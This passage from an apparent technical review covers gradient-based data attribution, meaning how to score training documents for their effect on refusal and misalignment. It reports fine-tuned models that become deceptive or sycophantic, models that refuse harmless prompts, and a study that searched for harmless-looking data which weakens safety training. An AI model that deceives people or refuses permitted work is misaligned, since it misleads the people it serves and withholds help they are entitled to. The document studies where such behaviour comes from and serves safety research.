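How a document's length affects the size of its gradient depends on whether the loss sums or averages the per-token losses. If the gradients of $T$ tokens had the same size and pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their sum would grow like $\sqrt{T}$ and the size of their average would shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The gradient of a 1,000-token document would then be 10 times as large as that of a 10-token document under a sum, and a tenth as large under an average.

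Both effects show up in practice. Chang and colleagues add up token gradients, and without unit normalization their method often returned long, irrelevant passages. LESS averages them, and there the short answers have the largest gradients. The paper compared plain dot products with cosines by using each to select fine-tuning data for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Random data: score (length) | Dot product: score (length) | Cosine: score (length) |
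| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA, questions in nine languages | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product yielded very short examples for every benchmark and did worse than random selection on two of them. With cosine similarity, the length varied with the task. The examples for MMLU stayed short, which makes sense because its answers are single letters.

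Another way to limit the effect of length is to use the same number of tokens from every response. The 2024 search for harmless-looking data that weakens safety training used only the first ten tokens of each. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use the whole text for a similar purpose in *Follow the Gradient*, because they consider truncation risky for longer documents. The first ten tokens may contain most of what matters in a refusal, but the harmful part of bad advice can come much later.

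### What unit normalization leaves in place

Two gradients can point in similar directions because their examples share a format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, lettered options and structured data, and compared the gradients by cosine in eight models. After they corrected for noise, the cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark with different kinds of format.

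They also found that LESS favored the target's answer format even though it uses cosines. Its selections for MMLU contained 3.7 times as many letter answers as the pool it chose from. So normalization can stop an answer from scoring high just because it is short, but a refusal in a numbered list can still match other numbered lists. A comparison set with the same format is still necessary.

Unit normalization also leaves the balance between the tokens of a document unchanged, because it divides all of them by the same number. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show why this matters. The usual training loss for a token is $-\log p$. They replace it with the negative log-odds, and the two gradients are related by

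$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks a token's gradient when its loss is low. Using the log-odds removes this factor, so a token that the model has learned well can still contribute to the document's score.

To test the change, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one setting, 50 documents taught each fact, and the training data also contained irrelevant documents worded like the queries. With the ordinary loss and plain dot products, 1 percent of the top 50 documents were ones that had taught the fact. Log-odds gradients raised this to 35 percent, and averaging only each document's ten highest token scores raised it to 100 percent. Gradient cosine was among the methods that did poorly in their main comparison.

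The answer to each of these queries was a single token, which a few tokens in the training document supplied. A refusal or a piece of bad advice spans a whole reply, so keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens may work less well for dispositions. The missing weight on tokens the model predicts confidently is still likely to matter, since a fine-tuned model will often be confident about phrases such as "I can't help with that".

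### The case for keeping gradient size

The size of a document's gradient can be part of its influence. In the example, a transcript with a single mild refusal, $(0.3,0,0,0)$, ties with B after unit normalization, even though B pushes the model toward refusal ten times as strongly. The ordinary influence score is the relevant estimate for predicting what would happen without a document, because the training run did not scale every document's gradient to the same size.

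Barshan and colleagues took 100 test images for a classifier of handwritten digits and, for each one, retrained the classifier without the training image that ranked highest by ordinary influence. This changed the parameters and the losses across the training set about ten times as much as removing the image that ranked highest by relative influence. They wanted to explain individual predictions, so they treated such broad effects as a nuisance. But a disposition is itself a broad effect, so penalizing documents that change many predictions may penalize some of its sources.

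Normalizing each prompt's gradient to length one changes the measurement function. The average is no longer the gradient of the behavior rate, because prompts where the rate could easily change count the same as prompts where it can hardly change. If a prompt's gradient is close to zero, its direction may be mostly sampling noise, and normalization gives that noise the same weight as any other prompt's gradient. Setting a minimum length to divide by would limit this, but it would add another setting to choose.

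Normalization reversed the result in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. The researchers scored 200 fine-tuning pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each pair, they simulated one training step and measured how it changed a simple linear model of when Llama refuses. Dividing each score by the length of the pair's gradient produced scores that correlated at −0.80 with the raw ones and reversed the order the researchers expected between the two groups, so they kept the raw scores.

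Dividing a score by a gradient's length can't change the score's sign, so a correlation this negative suggests that most of the scores had the same sign and that the lengths varied more than the scores did. For example, raw scores of 6 and 4 with gradient lengths of 6 and 2 become 1 and 2, which reverses their order. The result is a good reason to check both rankings, but weak evidence that the raw ranking was right, because the researchers relied on their expectation about the two groups and didn't retrain on data selected by the normalized scores.

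Chang and colleagues compared both kinds of score by their effect on a model, though only over a single training step. Passages from a 365-million-passage web corpus raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 1.95 percent when chosen by cosine, compared with 0.04 percent when chosen by dot product. They had expected normalization to reduce the effect somewhat, since it favors passages specific to the query, and they concluded that it removes noise. Another possible reason for the difference is that their optimizer limits the effect of unusually large gradients, so a passage's effect on the model may not grow in proportion to its gradient.

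*CompassPlay* (2026) compared the dot product and the cosine over longer training runs, in which a model earned rewards for writing problems whose gradients matched a reference gradient. On problems unlike the training problems, accuracy was higher with the dot product until about step 160 of 200. Over the last 50 steps, accuracy averaged 48.1 percent with the cosine and 45.2 percent with the dot product. Each measure had only one run, and both runs used the same seed.

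For a disposition, the most relevant evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues, who found that filtering bad advice by gradient cosine changed misalignment almost as much as filtering by EK-FAC. Ranking the examples by loss alone or by length alone did not predict misalignment well. Since both affect gradient size, this suggests that ignoring size lost little useful information in that dataset, where all the examples were bad advice in a similar format. A pretraining corpus varies far more in length and quality, so it makes sense to record each gradient's size during scoring. This takes almost no extra compute and allows a comparison between rankings that use size and rankings that ignore it.

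## Differences between prompts that the average hides

Entry $S_{ji}$ of the influence matrix is the score of document $i$ on prompt $j$. Two documents whose columns have the same mean can have very different effects on individual prompts, but an averaged query gives them the same score.

### Three documents with the same average

Suppose a researcher studies refusal using three harmful requests and three harmless ones that contain alarming words. One training document is a transcript of a receptionist who refuses all sorts of requests. Another is a refusal to explain lock-picking. The third is a guide for moderators on telling dangerous requests from ones that merely sound dangerous. A positive score means the document makes refusal more likely.

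| Prompt | Receptionist | Lock refusal | Guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick a neighbor's lock | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Write malware | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Forge a check | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Kill a frozen computer program | 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Shoot a portrait in low light | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| Blow up a photo to poster size | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged query ranks the three documents equally, although the guide has by far the largest effect on the model. The guide makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, and these two effects nearly cancel in the average.

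The average is still correct for the overall refusal rate on these six prompts, which the guide barely changes. But that rate mixes two things a developer would want to move in opposite directions. It also depends on the mix of prompts. If a share $q$ of them is harmful, the guide's average is

$$9q - 7(1-q) = 16q - 7,$$

which is zero when about 44 percent of the prompts are harmful. With only harmful prompts, the guide would rank first by a wide margin. With only harmless ones, it would rank last.

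### What to compute besides the mean

A few more numbers per document are enough to tell these cases apart.

| | Receptionist | Lock refusal | Guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Share of prompts with a positive score | 100% | 17% | 50% |
| Average over harmful prompts | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Average over harmless prompts | 1 | 0 | −7 |

The standard deviation shows that a document's effect varies, but not why. To help find out why, we can split the variance (the standard deviation squared) into a part between the groups and a part within them. For the guide, the split between harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all the variance, 64 of 64.7 units. For the lock refusal, it explains only 1 of 5 units.

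The share of positive scores keeps a prompt with a very large gradient from counting more than the others. But a score of 0.001 also counts as much as a score of 10, so it makes sense to ignore scores too close to zero for their sign to be reliable.

When the groups are known in advance, computing their averages requires one averaged query gradient per group instead of the full matrix. Subtracting the harmless group's gradient from the harmful group's gives a query for documents that help the model distinguish the two. On that query, the guide scores 16, the lock refusal 2 and the receptionist 0.

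If the groups are unknown, comparing the rows of the matrix can reveal them, because prompts that depend on the same documents have similar rows. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) computed the correlation between every pair of rows for 80 questions and 5 million pretraining documents. Many questions that required the same kind of reasoning, such as finding the slope between two points, had positively correlated rows even though the questions used different numbers. Most other pairs, including most pairs of factual questions, showed no correlation.

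A clustering algorithm can then group the prompts. *Datamodels* (2022) did this for the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It connected images whose predictions depended on similar training data and found distinct subpopulations within the labeled classes.

Rows are as long as the training set, which makes them awkward to compare directly. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) therefore clusters short vectors instead. It represents prompt $j$ by a vector $a_j$ and document $i$ by a vector $b_i$, chosen so that $S_{ji} = a_j^\top b_i$. For two prompts $j$ and $k$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

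$$\sum_i (S_{ji} - S_{ki})^2 \le \lVert a_j - a_k\rVert^2 \sum_i \lVert b_i\rVert^2.$$

Prompts with nearby vectors therefore have similar rows, and the clustering never has to handle the rows themselves.

### How much there is to store

For a fine-tuning set, keeping the whole matrix is easy. With 300 prompts and 25,000 examples, it has 7.5 million entries, which take 30 MB at 4 bytes each. With the same prompts and a billion pretraining documents, the matrix takes 1.2 TB.

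The software can avoid this by summarizing each document's column as soon as it has scored the document, then discarding the individual scores. The mean and the four measures in the table above take 20 GB for a billion documents. Keeping the full columns for the 100,000 documents with the most extreme summaries adds 120 MB.

Even the correlations between prompts can be computed without storing the matrix. They depend only on the sum of each row and on the sums of products $\sum_i S_{ji}S_{ki}$, which the software can update after every document. For 300 prompts, the sums of products form a table of 90,000 numbers. The harder requirement is still keeping 300 separate query gradients in memory during the pass through the corpus.

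Bergson, the library from Quirke and colleagues, is another option for smaller corpora. It can search saved document gradients with FAISS, a tool for fast approximate lookups. Each search returns only the documents that best match one query, so searching with the overall average could easily miss the guide. A separate search for each group would find it.

### Taking the maximum

*LESS* replaces the overall mean with a maximum. If $\mathcal{P}_1, \dots, \mathcal{P}_K$ are groups of prompts, its rule for document $i$ amounts to

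$$\max_{k}\ \mathrm{score}\big(i, \overline{\nabla f}_{\mathcal{P}_k}\big),$$

where $\overline{\nabla f}_{\mathcal{P}_k}$ is the average query gradient in group $k$ and the score is a cosine summed over several saved versions of the model. The groups follow the structure of each benchmark. MMLU has 57 subjects with five examples each, while TydiQA has nine languages with one example each, so for TydiQA there is nothing to average within a group.

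For the harmful and harmless groups above, the maximum of the group averages is 9 for the guide, 2 for the lock refusal and 1 for the receptionist, so the guide's effect is no longer hidden. But a document with the opposite effect, raising refusal of harmless requests by 9 and lowering refusal of harmful ones by 7, would also score 9, because the maximum ignores every group except the highest-scoring one. That suits LESS's goal of selecting useful data, but a list of the sources of refusal should separate those two documents.

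A maximum is also sensitive to differences in scale between prompts. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with 350 test prompts, 50 from each of seven benchmarks. The scores were LESS's cosines, which scale every gradient to length one, but average scores still differed widely between benchmarks and between prompts from the same benchmark.

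MMLU had the highest average influence, and more of the examples LESS selected had their largest effect on MMLU than on any other task. Even so, when Dai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10 percent of the data, the model scored 64.7 on MMLU with LESS's selection and 64.9 with a random selection.

Answer length may explain part of the difference in scale. Across six of the seven benchmarks, average influence was higher where the average answer was shorter (correlation −0.77). Across individual prompts, however, the correlation was close to zero.

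### Balancing the prompts with BIDS

Dai and colleagues' method, BIDS, first puts the prompts on the same scale. For each prompt, it subtracts the mean $\mu_j$ of its scores across all documents and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$\tilde S_{ji} = \frac{S_{ji} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

It then builds a training set $T$ one document at a time. At each step, it compares every remaining document with the average of those already chosen, and adds the one with the highest value of

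$$\max_j \left( \tilde S_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T} \tilde S_{jk} \right).$$

For example, suppose three documents have standardized scores $(3, 0)$, $(2.8, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ on two prompts. BIDS first picks the first document, which has the highest single score. It then picks the third document, because that improves the score on the second prompt by 2 and the second document improves neither score. Ranking by the mean or by the maximum would have picked the second document instead of the third.

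Dai and colleagues selected examples from UltraInteract, a large set of math, coding and logic problems, and trained Llama-3-8B on them. The table shows the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Selection rule | 5% of data | 10% | 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS's maximum over tasks | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Sum over all prompts | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Maximum over prompts | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
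| Maximum over prompts, standardized | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

The sum, which gives the same ranking as the plain mean, did worse than random selection at the two larger sizes. At those sizes, standardizing accounts for more of BIDS's gain than step-by-step selection does. On Mistral-7B, another open model, BIDS also had the highest average at 10 and 15 percent and tied with LESS at 5 percent.

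Four passes over the 15 percent of the data that BIDS selected gave a higher average than one pass over all the data, 47.1 against 46.9. But this lead depends on a single benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. BIDS scored 23.4 on it and the full dataset 17.5. Without IFEval, the full dataset has the higher average, 51.8 against 51.0.

BIDS is a method for choosing training data, and only its first step carries over easily to attribution. In the second step, a document's value depends on what BIDS has already chosen, so a strong source of refusal can receive little or no value if a similar document was chosen earlier. The first step, which standardizes the scores, does not have this problem. Subtracting $\mu_j$ changes every document's average by the same amount, so only the division by $\sigma_j$ can change the ranking. A researcher could estimate each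 $\sigma_j$ from a sample of documents, divide each prompt's query gradient by its $\sigma_j$, and still average the results into one query.

The step-by-step selection matters more when the goal is to build a training set. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), the 1,000 examples with the highest influence were all math problems from GSM8K, although the pool also contained general instructions. Training on them gave 26 percent accuracy on GSM8K itself, compared with 39 percent for a random selection. A stratified rule that used the same influence scores but spread the selection over different parts of the pool did better than random selection.

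*ATHENA* (2026), a method for choosing robot training data, scores each recorded demonstration separately for its effect on its own task and on all the other tasks. To handle differences in scale, it converts both scores to normalized ranks before combining them. Combining ranks in a similar way could keep one group of prompts from dominating a disposition query, but it would discard the sizes of the effects.

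### How much real prompts differ

In the bad-advice study, Paulo and colleagues sorted their 44 questions into three groups: safety and harm, everyday interpersonal advice, and persona and worldview. After OLMo was trained on wrong career advice, its misalignment rate varied substantially from question to question. The rate was generally highest for safety and harm questions, such as those about a child who may have swallowed a button battery and about scuba diving without training. Like the training examples, these are requests for advice. Questions about the model's political beliefs or its plans as ruler of the world are much less similar to the training data.

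These differences affect the averaged query, because centered judge scores give the most weight to questions whose answers vary most in score. But the different rates of misalignment could still come from the same training examples, if those examples promote misalignment on every question and some questions elicit it more easily. Consistent with this, scores computed from one group of questions worked reasonably well for the others.

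*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* offers more direct evidence that one training example can affect refusal differently for different kinds of requests. Its linear model of refusal assigns a weight to each of 75 features of Llama's internal activity. Each feature tends to respond to a certain kind of text, so the researchers could see which kinds of requests a training pair affected.

One pair is a request for a story about murdering a warthog and a refusal. Compared with the other pairs, its most unusual effect was on the feature for violent or sadistic scenes, whose weight moved toward refusal by 0.30. But other weights moved further toward refusal, by 0.53 for requests about religious and ethnic groups and by 0.94 for trivia and everyday productivity questions. The weight for copyright requests moved slightly toward compliance. The paper calls such side effects cross-feature interference.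 For another pair, a refusal to answer a crude question about anatomy, the most unusual effect was on a feature for ordinary, harmless inquiries.

On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the linear model correctly predicted refusal or compliance 69.6 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 68.0 percent from always guessing "complies". A change in one of its weights is therefore weak evidence that the refusal rate on that kind of request would change.

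The researchers also tried removing pairs whose main effects did not match their content. They tested the resulting models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the reported precision and recall imply these counts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Without the mismatched pairs | 96 | 28 |

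After the pairs were removed, the model refused fewer harmless prompts and almost as many harmful ones. The overall refusal rate, which fell from 67.5 to 62 percent, hides this difference. However, the experiment used one random seed and did not test removing an equal number of random pairs. Removing refusals of any kind could have had a similar effect.

### When one name covers several dispositions

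In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether emergent misalignment is one tendency or several. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behavior, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent counts as 0.5.

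They compared these eight numbers with the usual misalignment rate, which comes from eight general questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same general rate, the median difference on the behavior where they differed most was 0.28. Measuring the same model twice on different samples of test items gave a difference of 0.07. Models trained on insecure code had an average general rate of zero, but their discrimination had increased by 0.18.

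The eight behaviors still had a great deal in common. Domingues and colleagues broke their variation into independent components and found that the largest, which raised all eight together, accounted for 77.5 percent of it. If $p_k$ is the share of component $k$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

which is 1 if all the behaviors move together and 8 if they vary independently and equally. Here it was 1.63. Deception dominated the second component, and the third mostly reflected help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

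This low number is less reassuring for attribution than it appears. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before calculating $D$, so $D$ describes how models differ after training on the same data. It suggests that a model that becomes more deceptive than others also tends to become more toxic, but it doesn't show whether the documents that promote deception also promote toxicity.

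Even a single behavior, such as sycophancy, can vary between types of prompt. In the same study, agreement with users' political views rose by 0.25, while giving in when a user asks "Are you sure?" hardly changed, though the second estimate was much less precise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that changing one leaves the other largely intact.

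The evidence on refusal is mixed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that refusals of harmful requests share one internal direction across tasks, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests follow directions that vary with the task. This supports scoring the two separately. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pushing a model along any of several distinct refusal directions changed how often it refused by much the same amount, and that which direction was used mainly affected the style of the refusals.

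One training document can affect several directions inside a model at once, so finding separate directions does not show that they have separate sources in the training data. A more direct check is to average the influence matrix's scores over each group of prompts and correlate the averages across documents. If the correlation is high, a single average loses little information, but if it is low or negative, each group needs its own ranking of documents. The same $D$, computed from the correlations between rows, allows this check without predefined groups. Both checks need a comparison set first, so that a shared answer format doesn't make the rows look similar.

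The abstention query of Luo and colleagues would be a good candidate for splitting by question type. It includes questions with a false premise, but their main evaluation used only questions with no known answer. A training example that teaches a model to correct false premises could therefore rank high without affecting the rate they measured. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would take one more averaged query.

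## How much the result depends on the prompts chosen

A researcher who writes 300 requests to measure refusal could just as well have written 300 others. Those would have given a somewhat different averaged query gradient, and therefore different scores and top-ranked documents. Splitting the prompts into groups doesn't avoid this problem, because each group is also a sample.

### The standard error of an averaged score

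Suppose the researcher draws $M$ prompts independently from a larger population, such as all the harmful requests that users might send. Document $i$ has the averaged score $\bar S_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j S_{ji}$. If its scores on single prompts have variance $\sigma_i^2$ across the population, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S_i) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j=1}^M \sigma_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{M}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar S_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt M},$$

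where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the document's scores in the sample, computed with $M-1$ in the denominator. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

The receptionist's transcript, the lock refusal and the moderators' guide each averaged a score of 1 over three harmful and three harmless prompts. Their standard errors are 0, 1.0 and 3.6, so the guide's average could easily be negative in another sample of six. But the 3.6 figure applies only if the number of harmful prompts also varies by chance. If the researcher always uses three of each kind, only the variation within each kind matters, and the guide's standard error falls to 0.4. Fixing the mix in advance is therefore an easy way to make the ranking steadier.

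It is better to compare two documents by the difference in their scores on each prompt. Suppose document A scores 10, 2 and 6 on three prompts and document B scores 9, 1 and 5. A scores exactly 1 more on every prompt, so the standard error of the difference is zero. The averages are 6 and 5, each with a standard error of 2.3, so the order would look uncertain if we considered only the averages and their standard errors.

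The top of a long ranking needs more caution. If 10 million documents had no effect on refusal and their averaged scores were normally distributed around zero, about one of them would still score more than 5.2 standard errors above zero. The document that ranks first usually owes part of its high score to the particular prompts chosen, so its score tends to fall on new prompts.

### Bootstrapping and comparing lists

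The standard error describes one document at a time. The bootstrap shows how much the whole ranking would vary, by treating the prompt set as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw 300 prompts from the 300 with replacement, so that some appear several times and about 37 percent don't appear at all.
2. Average their rows of the influence matrix and rank the documents.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. For each document, report the range of its averaged scores and how often it reached the top 100.

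Resampling the prompts needs no new gradients if the researcher has kept the influence matrix. Otherwise, the researcher can divide the 300 prompts at random into 20 batches of 15, keep one averaged query gradient per batch and resample the batches. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these gradients take 560 GB of memory, compared with 8.4 TB for one gradient per prompt.

Two rankings can agree overall and still disagree at the top, so it helps to report both kinds of agreement. Spearman's rank correlation covers the whole list. For the top $k$, a common measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share $m$ documents, it equals

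$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m}.$$

Two top-five lists that share four documents have an overlap of 0.67, and two that share only two have an overlap of 0.25. If scores are normally distributed, two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 share only about 54 percent of their top 1 percent.

Comparing a subset of the prompts with the full set overstates stability, because the subset's scores count toward both averages. Even if every score were pure noise, the averages over 22 of 44 prompts would have a correlation of $\sqrt{22/44} \approx 0.71$ with the averages over all 44. Comparing two halves that share no prompts avoids this.

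### Why rewordings add little

Language models make it easy to turn 30 questions into 300 prompts by writing each one in 10 ways. But the standard error above assumes independent prompts, and two wordings of one question mostly repeat the same information. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a document's scores on two wordings of the same question. A share $\rho$ of the variance then comes from the question and $1-\rho$ from the wording. With $K$ questions in $n$ wordings each,

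$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S_i) = \sigma_i^2\left(\frac{\rho}{K} + \frac{1-\rho}{Kn}\right).$$

Setting this equal to $\sigma_i^2 / M_{\text{eff}}$ gives the number of independent prompts that would have the same error:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n} = \frac{30}{0.8 + 0.02} \approx 37 \quad\text{for } K = 30,\ n = 10,\ \rho = 0.8.$$

| Questions | Wordings of each | Prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
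| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 37 |
| 30 | no limit | no limit | 37.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 71 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Thirty new questions improve the estimate far more than 270 rewordings. Treating the 300 rewordings as independent also makes the standard error almost three times too small. A bootstrap also understates the standard error unless it resamples whole questions, each with all its wordings. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly resamples whole groups of tasks to test whether judge models can still find the faulty step in a record after another model has rephrased that step. The rephrasing changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 4.9, so the test detected no effect.

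Rewording the questions helps when all 30 share a phrase such as "How do I", because varied wordings average out the phrase's effect, which adding more questions of the same form doesn't do.

The value of 0.8 is only an assumption. Nobody seems to have published a test that compares influence rankings computed from two wordings of the same prompt set. Researchers have more evidence on how rewording changes a model's answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) studies a model's judgments about countries. Changing the deployment context shifted these judgments by a statistically significant amount in 37 percent of comparisons, while changing the wording did so in 10 percent. If query gradients behave similarly, varying the setting in which a question appears would add more information than rephrasing it.

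*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks, but that the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The effect can also depend on the kind of paraphrase. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), changing the grammatical voice lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra by almost 12 percent, while swapping in synonyms raised its accuracy on econometrics by 5.6 percent. Paraphrasing without controlling the kind of change hid these effects and sometimes reversed them.

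A gradient can change even when the answer doesn't, so these results don't establish how stable the rankings are. Yu and colleagues' tests with made-up facts suggest that wording can matter a great deal. Each fact had one document, and the queries used a format that none of those documents used. TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients, found the right document about 90 percent of the time. When the training data also contained irrelevant documents in the query's format, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC also got worse. With a differently worded query, the irrelevant documents would presumably have matched less closely and ranked lower.

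*Under the Influence* already provides material for a direct test. It states each fact in three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y", and counts a fact as learned only if the model gets all three right. Ranking the training sentences separately for each wording would show how much the top ten changes. For a disposition, one would also compare rankings across wordings of the same question with rankings across different questions to estimate $\rho$. Retraining without each wording's top documents would then show whether the differences between the lists matter.

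### Two studies with different results

Two studies have varied the set of prompts used for a disposition. In the bad-advice study, Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores from 22, 36 or all 44 of their questions. They sorted the training examples by each set of scores, divided them into tenths and trained a separate model on each tenth. The relationship between a tenth's rank and the misalignment rate of the model trained on it was very similar for all three sets.

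They also computed scores from only one of their three question categories, and these scores still predicted misalignment on the other two. Scores from the matching category predicted it slightly better. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of 22 with 44, because the categories have no questions in common.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* found much less agreement with many more prompts. The researchers fitted their linear model of refusal to each of three random samples of 2,000 harmful requests. The weights pointed in broadly the same direction, with cosines of 0.79 to 0.81 between samples, and 77 to 80 percent of them kept the same sign. But any two samples shared two to four of the five features with the largest weights (an overlap of 0.25 to 0.67) and 11 to 14 of the top 20 (0.38 to 0.54).

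The scores of training pairs were also unstable. The difference between the average scores of the refusals and the helpful answers ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations across the three samples, so which group scored higher depended on the sample. The samples probably had about a third of their prompts in common, since they came from the same pool of roughly 5,500, and fully separate samples might have agreed even less.

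| | Paulo and colleagues | *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts compared | 22, 36 or 44 questions | Three samples of 2,000 requests |
| Object ranked | 5,900 training examples | 75 feature weights, then 200 training pairs |
| Measurement | Judge scores, centered within each question | Log-probability of "I can't" |
| Test | Misalignment after training on each tenth | Agreement between the weights and between the top features |

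The most important difference is probably what is being ranked. A plain average over 2,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only about 2 percent of the spread between prompts. The feature weights, however, come from a regression, which can shift weight between features that tend to be active together. One feature, a weak detector of general requests for information, had the largest weight in a fit to 5,326 harmful prompts, but it ranked fourth, second, and outside the top ten in the three small samples. The researchers regard its large positive weight as an artifact that offsets the negative weights of other features, because the model refuses less often when this feature is active.

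The scores of training pairs are then unstable too. A pair's score is $\sum_k \Delta W_k W_k$, where $W_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ and $\Delta W_k$ is its change after training on the pair. If a weight has the opposite sign in another sample, its term in the score also changes sign, even if training on the pair moves the weight in the same direction. An averaged influence score has no term that changes sign in this way.

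The choice of prompts also affects the two measurements differently. On the log scale, requests with a tiny probability of refusal can have a large effect on the regression, while centering the judge scores removes much of what is specific to each question.

The test by Paulo and colleagues is less strict, because each tenth contains 590 examples and two rankings could order those examples quite differently without changing the result. Their finding supports using a few dozen questions to sort a uniform fine-tuning set into broad groups. It gives less reason to trust the exact top 100 out of millions of pretraining documents, since finding those is closer to finding the top five features.

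*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* found better agreement with more prompts. Between a set of 5,326 harmful requests and a set of 3,986, the weights had a cosine similarity of 0.96 and the scores of the training pairs had a rank correlation of 0.86. The two top-50 lists, drawn from 200 training pairs, had 40 pairs in common (a Jaccard overlap of 0.67), compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. However, the two sets of requests share many prompts. Replacing either set with one that was half harmless lowered the rank correlation to between 0.63 and 0.72.

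### Training runs and sampled answers

Rankings also vary for reasons unrelated to the questions. Suppose a researcher averages over $R$ training runs, $K$ questions, $n$ wordings of each and $G$ sampled answers per wording. If these sources contribute independently, the variance of a document's score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S_i) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{Kn} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{KnG}.$$

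Sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only the last term. If Paulo and colleagues had sampled two answers to each of 220 questions instead of 10 to each of 44, the last term would have stayed the same and the question term would have been one-fifth as large, assuming they could write 220 genuinely different questions. A bootstrap can account for both sources of variation by resampling questions, then answers within each question, and recentering the judge scores each time.

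Adding prompts does not reduce the first term, the variation between training runs. Whether that variation counts as an error depends on the purpose. A researcher explaining one finished model can treat its training run as fixed, but one who wants to know how a dataset affects models in general has to include the variation.

Paulo and colleagues report correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different seeds of the same model. If the scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.8 means that two runs share a little over half of their top tenth and about 40 percent of their top 1 percent. The correlations probably also reflect differences in the sampled answers, because each run's fine-tuned model generates new ones.

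Agreement can be much lower. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, changing one thing at a time between runs. The table shows the rank correlation between runs and, in brackets, the overlap of their top tenths. The top tenths of two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10 percent.

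| Changed between runs | Influence functions | Gradient cosine | Retraining without the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting parameters | 0.01 (26%) | 0.87 (55%) | 0.04 (19%) |
| Data order | 0.07 (33%) | 0.96 (71%) | 0.05 (17%) |
| Batch size | 0.01 (30%) | 0.95 (72%) | 0.12 (27%) |

The last column shows that the true effect of removing one example was almost unrelated between runs, so even a perfect attribution method would have been unstable. Gradient cosine was stable even though the true effects weren't, and it was among the worst methods at finding poisoned examples. The seed correlations from Paulo and colleagues also seem to be for gradient cosine, so they are better evidence that the rankings agree across runs than that the examples have the same effects in every run.

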